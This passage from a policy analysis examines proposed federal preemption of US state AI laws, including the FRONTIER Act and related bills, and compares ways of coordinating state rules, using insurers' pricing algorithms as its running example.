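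The sponsors replied that risks from AI cross state lines and that people's protection should not depend on their zip code. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) described the plan as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers", because state attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties.

### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases, which republishes statements from members of Congress. They introduced the revised bill as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on it and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1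 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a risk framework and have it audited. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed evaluator.

An ordinary pricing model falls far below the first tier's threshold. Fitting a generalized linear model with 100 variables to 10 million policies takes on the order of 10¹² operations, and the threshold is about a hundred trillion times higher.

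*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reporting. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. States could still regulate how companies use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own agencies. The word "new" could be read to spare laws already on the books, but according to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at existing laws in California, New York and Illinois.

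ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the changes but warned that poor drafting might extend the preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers. The incident-reporting clause, for example, covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the failure of a safety measure, and that part of the clause is not limited to catastrophic harm or to frontier models. The bill also counts a company that trains a model "for internal use" as a developer. If Maryland required health insurers to report whenever their own software denied treatment without a doctor's review, an insurer that had built the software could argue that the FRONTIER Act preempts the rule. A court might reject the argument because the clause's heading refers to "frontier AI", but Congress could prevent the dispute by adding the word "catastrophic".

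### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Would it displace state laws on using AI in decisions? | Federal duties in their place | Does preemption expire? | Effect on state insurance rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium (May 2025) | Yes, along with laws on development | None | After ten years | No exemption, though reverse preemption might save some rules |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Only those that unduly burden use | A light national standard, not yet written | Left to Congress | Depends on what counts as an undue burden |
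| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | No | Risk plans, audits and incident reports for large frontier developers | After three years | Rules on use stay, but tests before deployment are in doubt |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | No, apart from possible overlap in incident reporting | Three tiers of duties for frontier developers | No | The preemption section does not mention insurance, and most rules stay |
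| Revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act (late 2026) | No, if the state law is stronger | Federal evaluation of advanced models, with power to block them | No preemption of stronger laws | Stronger state rules stay |

Two other proposals are harder to compare. In September 2026 Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require AI developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Reuters' report on the talks. The government could block the release of certain models, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text. Its federal duties would apply only to the most advanced models. If the override covered other AI systems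 too, a state could lose its rule on insurers' software to a federal law that addressed risks such as biological weapons instead.

The other was a bill that Politico published in October, after the AI company Anthropic had been circulating it in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. The government would have had to convince a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so the leaked text doesn't reliably show what the company would accept on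 insurance or other decisions.

Three recent bills would not preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced one of them, the SAFE AI Act, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The others are a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

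### Three state rules under a general federal ban

Reverse preemption matters most if Congress revives something like the 2025 moratorium. If the new moratorium barred states from enforcing any law on automated decisions and did not mention insurance, the three conditions from *Humana* would lead to different results for three kinds of state rule.

| | Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' algorithms | Virginia's AI bulletin | Colorado's 2026 general AI law, applied to a title insurer |
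|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ban avoid specifically relating to insurance? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the state enact its rule to regulate insurance? | Yes | Yes for the statutes behind it, doubtful for the bulletin | Probably not |
| Would the ban invalidate, impair or supersede the rule? | Yes | Yes, if the ban covers guidance | Yes |
| Likely result | The state law survives | The statutes survive, but the bulletin might not | The federal ban prevails |

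Colorado's 2021 law is the easiest case, because the legislature wrote it only for insurers and it governs how they price and sell policies and pay claims. Section 2(b) is meant to stop courts from inferring that Congress included insurance just because it banned all state laws on automated decisions. But that protection could be lost if the ban defined automated decisions as those about "jobs, credit, housing or insurance". The first condition would then probably fail, though a court would have to decide whether one word in a list is enough to relate "specifically" to insurance.

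If the auto insurer cited the federal ban and refused to tell Virginia's examiners how it tested its pricing model, the examiners could rely on the state's examination law, which lets them inspect an insurer's records whether or not the records concern AI. They could also enforce the older ban on unfair discrimination. Both statutes should survive because they regulate insurance. The state would be less able to insist that the insurer create a written AI program, because that expectation comes from the bulletin. Virginia could reduce this risk by putting the bulletin's main points into an insurance statute, but it would lose the speed that made a bulletin attractive.

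The general law is in the weakest position. The 2026 Act requires a Colorado insurer that sells only title insurance to explain an adverse automated decision, but it imposes the same duty on landlords, lenders and hospitals. The state could cite *Fabe*, in which the Supreme Court protected part of an Ohio statute to the extent that it served policyholders, and argue that the Act regulates insurance whenever an insurer makes a decision about a policy. But the Ohio statute was written specifically for insurance companies. Even a court that accepted Colorado's argument would probably not extend it to an insurer's hiring software, because choosing employees is not the business of insurance.

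A state that wants its AI rules to survive a federal ban therefore has a reason to write a separate statute for insurers. Such a statute would protect people who buy insurance but not renters or job applicants. It would also make state AI law less uniform, since a state would need one law for insurers and another for everyone else.

The Maryland example would be easier because the FRONTIER Act's preemption section does not mention insurance. If Maryland put its reporting rule in an insurance statute, it would have a good claim to reverse preemption. Neither the state nor a hospital that built its own surgery-scheduling software could use that argument to defend a similar state reporting rule on patients' behalf.

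### A uniform rule or fewer rules

The moratorium would have created uniformity only by leaving every state without AI-specific rules. The executive order is similar, because its task force can ask courts to strike down state laws but cannot write replacements. The only new standard the order proposed was a disclosure standard for AI models.

The June draft would have done some of each. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" frontier safety laws from California, New York and Illinois. The federal version would have changed some details, such as the definition of a critical safety incident and the penalties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Developers would still have had national duties on the same subjects. California also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the draft would have ended that duty for small developers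 without replacing it. Another California law requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. The draft would have displaced part of that law and offered voluntary standards instead.

Trahan's office defended the first change as a way to spare start-ups and open-source developers. That is a reasonable policy, but it is an argument for less regulation, and a state could adopt the same exemption without a federal law.

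The June draft's national transparency and auditing duties would have lapsed after three years, along with its preemption of state laws, unless Congress renewed them. Trahan's office said this would force Congress to stay engaged. If Congress failed to act, states could pass their own laws again, and developers would face different rules after paying to comply with the federal ones.

The July bill has the opposite problem, since its preemption never expires. ARI also objected that preemption would start at once, while the federal market for outside evaluators would take years to build. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, Illinois would immediately lose the power to enforce its audit requirement. The new under secretary would have 180 days to write rules for licensing evaluators, who would then have to apply, hire staff and sign contracts before assessing any models. Congress could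 close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one starts.

The sponsors' best answer is that the July bill preempts state law only in the areas it regulates. Their summary says the clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", which is mostly true apart from the incident-reporting language. Representative Scott Peters, who supported both versions, said that comments on the June draft had produced a better bill (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). He wanted uniform safety standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

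That would help the handful of companies that build frontier models, but not the auto insurer, which would still have to follow the AI rules of twenty states. The newest bills would not give even frontier developers complete uniformity, because any state could still require more.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The July version of the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no later action as of September. That month, the Senate negotiators discussed a possible committee vote on their own plan, after Cruz canceled one before the August recess. By December 4 the debate centered on Trahan's revision, the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft, and Schiff's bill.

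Meanwhile, the White House was setting requirements for frontier developers without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues reported that its SI Force gave developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. State laws on insurance, hiring, credit and housing remained in force, subject to court challenges and pressure from the 2025 order. Any bill that Congress does not pass by the end of its two-year session on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

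## Coordination arrangements compared

A new Congress could choose a different design, and the states' record provides evidence on several designs. The table compares twelve cases by whether anyone measured the outcome, whether other states learned from it, whether costs or risks crossed state lines, and whether companies could escape the rule.

| Case | Measured? | Learned from? | Spilled over? | Escaped? |
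|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's insurance program, 1998–2001 | Yes, officials counted insured children | Yes, states copied successful states | Little sign of it | Does not apply |
| Solvency accreditation | Insolvencies fell, but the program's share is unknown | The laws spread mainly under pressure | Yes, failed insurers left claims in many states | Partly, through captives |
| Agent licensing after 1999 | Only the number of states that complied | Not much, since a deadline drove adoption | Yes, where states admitted agents without criminal record checks | Possibly, through a home state with weak checks |
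| Data security model law | No | Unclear | Probably, since one insurer holds data from many states | Not known |
| Product compact | Filings and speed, but not results for customers | Yes, members revised shared standards | Yes, a joint standard weakened a Colorado protection | Yes, by choosing where to file |
| Life insurers' captives | Yes, with strong assumptions | States copied the business, but secrecy hid the risk | Yes, through guaranty funds | Yes |
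| Home insurance prices | Yes | No sign of it | Yes, prices rose in other states | Partly, through surplus lines |
| Colorado's rules on insurers' algorithms | No published results | Its numerical test did not spread | Little sign of it | Only through surplus lines |
| AI bulletin and 12-state pilot | The questions, but not effects on customers | Yes, about wording | Little sign of it | Only through surplus lines |
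| Laws on AI in health denials | Not yet | Yes, about wording | Little sign of it | Yes, through self-funded plans |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | No, the state repealed it first | About politics only | Untested | Untested |
| New York City's bias audits | Compliance, but not hiring | Perhaps, in Colorado's draft rules | Little sign of it | Yes, employers judged their own coverage |

Governments mostly counted what was easiest to count, such as laws passed, filings approved or audits posted. Only four cases have figures on outcomes, and in each, researchers could use similar records from many states. The home insurance study also needed states with different rules to compare. States therefore seem to learn more from keeping similar records than from adopting the same rules.

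The cases differ most in how much they affect other states. An insolvent insurer leaves unpaid claims wherever it sold policies, while a Colorado limit on the use of credit scores mainly changes what Coloradans pay. A national rule would stop companies from avoiding regulation by changing states, but they could still avoid it in other ways. If Congress copied New York City's hiring law, including its narrow definition of a covered tool, employers across the country could decide that the law did not apply to them.

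### Eight ways to combine common rules with trials

| Arrangement | Who decides | What can still vary | Why states would take part | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and examination forms | Each state, using a common text | Legal tests, limits and penalties | It saves them drafting work | States edit the text until the answers no longer match |
| Accreditation | An association of regulators sets a minimum, and legislatures enact it | Anything above or outside the minimum | Local companies want other states to accept their regulator's work | States pass the laws but supervise poorly |
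| Mutual recognition or deemed compliance | The regulator whose rule counts | Each state's rule for its own companies | Local companies can sell elsewhere at less cost | Companies pick the weakest rule, or the rule that counts is unfinished |
| Interstate compact | A joint commission | Subjects outside the compact, and opt-outs | Faster reviews and shared experts | States leave, or courts protect a state's statute |
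| Federal floor | Congress or a federal agency | Anything stricter | They have no choice about the minimum | Companies still face many rules |
| Conditional preemption with a deadline | States that meet the standard in time | How they meet it | They keep their authority | States do the minimum, or doubt the threat |
| Preemption that expires | Congress, for a fixed period | Subjects that Congress leaves alone | They have no choice until it ends | Nobody collects evidence before it ends |
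| Waivers for states that test and report | A state proposes and a federal agency approves | The approved departures | A waiver is their only way to depart from the federal rule | A hostile administration refuses or cancels them |

Congress and the states could combine several of these arrangements. For example, a federal floor could require every state to use the same form.

### Shared texts and the groups that draft them

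A shared form takes the fewest resources of these arrangements, but someone has to write it and keep the answers comparable. The NAIC writes the form for insurance, though states and insurers can still set their own thresholds under its AI questions. Outside insurance, several groups of legislators have tried to coordinate.

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had more than 200 lawmakers of both parties from more than 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), the nonprofit that convened it. Its open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, said that one lawmaker's model bill did not imply endorsement by the others. Colorado's 2024 Act came out of this group. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that no other state had passed a similar law by September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum stopped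 coordinating the group in February 2025.

A much smaller group formed that year on the messaging app Signal. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reported that the group had nine members from seven states, none of them Republicans, who shared bill text and compared what lobbyists told them. Its founder, the New York legislator Alex Bores, said states would sometimes need different rules, but "those should be intentional". While working on New York's AI safety law, he and his co-sponsor set aside a weakened section on outside audits, partly because others in the group feared it would become the most that any state could pass. That may have been good strategy, but as a result New York did not learn how the weaker audits would work.

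Conservatives have their own organization for drafting model laws, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). It has more than 2,000 state legislators as members, according to its *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026), and the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* found signs of ALEC's model AI act in several states' efforts. If Democratic and Republican states each settled on one text, companies would have only two sets of rules to follow, but researchers would struggle to separate the effects of the laws from other differences between those states. A cross-party task force described in Future Caucus' *National Task Force on State AI Policy* might reduce the split.

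Princeton University started a forum for state legislators in September 2025. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) described it as focused on "knowledge building rather than outcomes". Its sessions are private so legislators can speak frankly, but the public cannot check what they learn.

The Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, has written widely adopted texts such as the Uniform Commercial Code. Its drafting committees include commissioners from several states and usually a law professor, and typically meet three times a year, according to the commission's *Drafting Committees*. In September 2023 the commission announced a study of state governments' own use of AI. The study's charge covered audits, bias and appeals, according to CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade group. In April 2026 the commission's *Study Committees* still listed the project, which places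 it at the stage before drafting.

Federal preemption is unlikely to make that work useless, because the federal proposals reviewed in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in North Carolina, exempt what state governments buy. But a uniform law on government AI would not cover employers, lenders or landlords. None of these coordinating groups has the NAIC's main advantage, which is that its members can demand records from companies.

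### Accreditation, recognition and compacts for AI

Accreditation would be hard to copy outside insurance. It works because insurers based in an unaccredited state could face duplicate examinations. States do not routinely examine employers or landlords, so they would lose nothing if their state were unaccredited. Within insurance, the NAIC could accredit departments for their ability to test models. The auto insurer in the earlier examples would then want Ohio to hire people who can test models, because the other nineteen states might accept their work. Accreditation reviewers would have to check actual examinations as well as laws.

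Mutual recognition works only if the home regulator protects people in other states. Ohio's regulator has little reason to search for a problem that affects only drivers in Virginia. Other states could recognize Ohio's test on the condition that it reports results for each state separately, and Virginia could keep the right to act on the results for its drivers. A deemed-compliance clause should also require a company to obey the other rule, unlike Colorado's clause, which requires only that insurers be subject to it.

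States could share experts through a compact without settling their disputes about fairness. The compact commission's staff could maintain test data, examine vendors' models and publish their findings, while each state decided how large a gap between groups to allow. This would avoid most of the problem in *Amica*, because the commission would not override any state's statute. The states would still need to fund the commission without making it depend on the companies it examined.

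### A federal floor

The federal health privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 law, are an example of a floor. They normally override a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs the federal one's purposes. But a state privacy law stays in force despite such a conflict if it is "more stringent". eCFR's *Preemption of State Law* defines this to include laws that restrict disclosure further, give patients more access to their records or require companies to keep more detailed ones. A state can also ask the federal health department for an exception on other grounds, such as preventing fraud.

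Companies have to follow both federal and state law where the two do not conflict (HHS 2003). A federal floor therefore protects people in states with weak laws but does little to reduce the number of rules. It can also leave companies unsure which state rules still apply. HHS will not decide whether a state law is more stringent unless an exception request requires it, so companies may have to wait for a court to rule.

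That question would be harder for AI. Suppose a federal floor barred insurers from estimating customers' race without their consent, while a state required such estimates to test for discrimination. The state's rule would be stricter about discrimination but weaker about privacy. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by listing the state requirements it wanted to protect, or by giving an agency ninety days to answer questions about those requirements. Vague limits would make the disputes worse. According to the legal website Just Security, the White House's preferred phrase, "undue burden", has no established meaning in preemption law.

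### Deadlines and expiry dates

Congress could set a deadline for AI rules, as it did for agent licensing in 1999. For example, it could give states until 2030 to collect a common report on adverse decisions, then apply a federal reporting rule in any state that had not done so. The 1999 law required only a majority of states to comply, so several large states could hold out. A deadline that applied to each state separately would prevent that.

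For the fallback rule to cover insurance, Congress would have to write it to relate specifically to insurance. State regulators have reason to take that possibility seriously. Law360's *What Trump order limiting state AI regs means for insurers* (2025) described action by Congress to avoid the delays of state-based regulation as a much greater threat to state rules than the president's order.

Congress can also preempt state law only through a federal rule that gives private parties rights or duties. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on state laws authorizing sports betting because the ban gave orders to states instead of regulating private conduct. Congress can still deregulate an industry, as it did in 1978 when it barred states from regulating airline fares, routes and services. The Court treats that law as giving airlines a right to make those choices.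 A federal law that ordered states to stop regulating AI, but gave companies no rights or duties, would be open to challenge.

An expiry date makes a mistaken preemption easier to undo. Bullock argues in *AI Federalism* (2025) that nobody can divide authority over a new technology correctly in advance. Lawmakers in the early years of electricity could not have foreseen the long-distance power grid, and Congress did not take over regulation of interstate wholesale electricity sales until 1935. Bullock therefore recommends narrow preemption in stages, with each stage matching a federal policy that replaces the state laws.

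The history of food labels supports waiting for an actual conflict. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that Congress replaced Vermont's labeling rule for genetically modified food less than a month after it took effect. But many experts already thought the Vermont rule was misguided, and food companies wanted a national standard. Congress might take much longer to agree on AI. Bullock concedes that preemption in stages may be harder to pass now than it was in the twentieth century, and that early state rules can be hard to undo.

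The three-year term in the June 2026 draft might also be too short for Congress to learn much. If a federal agency took a year to write its rules and companies took another year to comply, Congress would have one year of results before it had to decide on renewal, or possibly none if no one were required to report them. Congress could instead start the term when the federal rule took effect and require the agency to publish its findings six months before preemption ended.

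### California's waiver

In 1967 Congress stopped states from setting their own emission limits for new cars but let California, which had started setting its own a decade earlier, apply for waivers. One of California's senators said the state would serve as a "testing agent" for the country, according to *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a September 2026 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. To get a waiver, California must determine that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can refuse only if that determination is arbitrary, the state has no compelling and extraordinary need, or the standards are inconsistent with part of the federal law.

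Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards only if they make no changes and give manufacturers two years' notice. A carmaker therefore has to meet at most two sets of standards. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards, and California's air agency estimated that the states following them accounted for about 40 percent of newly registered cars and light trucks.

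The federal government borrowed much of its first set of emission standards from California. In 1988 California required carmakers to install systems that detect emission faults, and Congress did the same two years later. Few of the insurance cases offer such clear evidence that a trial in one state shaped national policy. But California has an enormous car market, and vendors might stop selling in a small state with an AI waiver.

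The EPA granted California more than 100 waivers and refused only one in full. In February 2025 the agency relabeled three existing waivers as rules, which allowed Congress to repeal them with a simple majority in the Senate, as it did that June. The EPA tried to do the same with six more waivers in the summer of 2026, but Judge Beryl Howell blocked it on September 2. Shepardson (2026) reported in *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules* that the administration had appealed and that California's challenge to the 2025 repeal was still pending. Companies and states had planned around those waivers, so the dispute imposed costs on them whatever its outcome.

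An AI waiver could keep the best features of this design and fix some of its weaknesses. Any state could apply, others could copy its rule exactly, and Congress could cap the number of different rules at three. Each waiver would have a fixed term, and the agency could end it early only for reasons listed in the statute. California's waivers allow only standards that are at least as protective overall as federal ones, so they cannot show whether a federal rule is stricter than necessary. An AI waiver could let one state try a lighter rule and another a stricter one, provided both published the results.

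### One pricing model in twenty states

The auto insurer's choice of arrangement would be simple if it cared only about the number of filings. Regulators also need to learn something from them. The counts below are for one year and rest on these assumptions:

- With no coordination, each of the twenty states requires its own test.
- Under a shared form, every state uses the same test on its own drivers and gets its own filing.
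- Under mutual recognition, Ohio tests all the insurer's drivers as one group, and the insurer sends proof to the other nineteen states.
- Under a federal floor, a federal agency requires one test with separate results for each state, and five states add their own.
- Under waivers, the same federal test applies everywhere, and three states also try tests of their own.

| Arrangement | Different tests | Times the insurer runs a test | Filings | What regulators could learn |
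|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 20 | 20 | 20 | Little, because no two results are comparable |
| Shared form | 1 | 20 | 20 | Where the model causes problems, but not whether another test is better |
| Mutual recognition | 1 | 1 | 20, of which 19 are proofs | The average result across all twenty states |
| Federal floor | 6 | 25 | 6 | Where problems occur, and perhaps whether the five extra tests find more |
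| Waivers | 4 | 23 | 4 | Where problems occur, and how three new tests compare with the federal one |

Once an insurer has built a test, running it on another state's drivers costs little, so the first column is the better guide to cost. The shared form could also require one filing instead of twenty if the states set up a common portal.

The difference between a result for each state and one average can be large. Assume the insurer covers 400 Black and 1,600 White drivers in each state, and that premiums vary by a standard deviation of $300 after accounting for expected claims. The margin of error for the gap between the two groups in one state is then:

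1.96 × $300 × √(1/400 + 1/1,600) ≈ $33

For all twenty states together, the figure is about $7. If Black drivers paid $20 too much in every state, a regulator with only one state's figures would usually miss the gap, but the combined figures would show it clearly. If they paid $60 too much in Virginia and nothing extra elsewhere, the average gap would be only $3, and Ohio's single test would probably miss the overcharge, though Virginia's own result would probably reveal it. Regulators therefore need both the state results and the combined ones, which the shared form, the floor and the waivers can all provide. These figures don't account for errors in estimating drivers' race, which could hide or exaggerate a gap.

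### What a useful trial would publish

Suppose Virginia wanted to know whether auto insurers should have to search every year for a less discriminatory pricing model. Before starting, it would publish a plan with five parts:

1. A common outcome measure: the gap in premiums between groups that expected claims do not explain. Every insurer would calculate it in the same way, and other states could use it too.
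2. A baseline: the same measure for the year before the trial.
3. Costs: the insurers' spending, the department's staff hours, and any change in average premiums or refusals of coverage.
4. A comparison group: of forty insurers, Virginia would draw lots to choose twenty that start now, while the other twenty start after two years.
5. An end date: the requirement would lapse after the trial unless legislators renewed it, and the duty to publish results would last longer than the requirement.

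For example, the average gap might start at $60 in both groups and fall after two years to $35 among insurers subject to the new requirement and $50 among the others. The requirement would then have reduced the gap by about $15. Measuring only the first group would give a reduction of $25, which includes the $10 fall that happened without the requirement. With only twenty insurers in each group, the $15 could be partly due to chance, so Virginia should publish a margin of error. A second state could run the same trial to narrow that margin.

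If the twenty insurers covered 100,000 Black drivers, a $15 reduction would save those drivers $1.5 million a year. If the insurers and the department together spent $1 million a year, the savings would exceed their spending, but the insurers may have recovered the $1.5 million by charging other drivers more. The trial should therefore report what everyone paid. Legislators would still have to decide whether to shift those costs.

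A department that cannot examine forty models at once has to choose an order, although it is fair to object that drawing lots makes some insurers bear the costs earlier and some drivers wait longer for protection. To protect insurers' models, Virginia could publish results for groups of insurers rather than individual companies, as Colorado's law already allows. Virginia should also commit to publishing the results before they are known, because officials who backed the requirement would have little reason to announce a failure.
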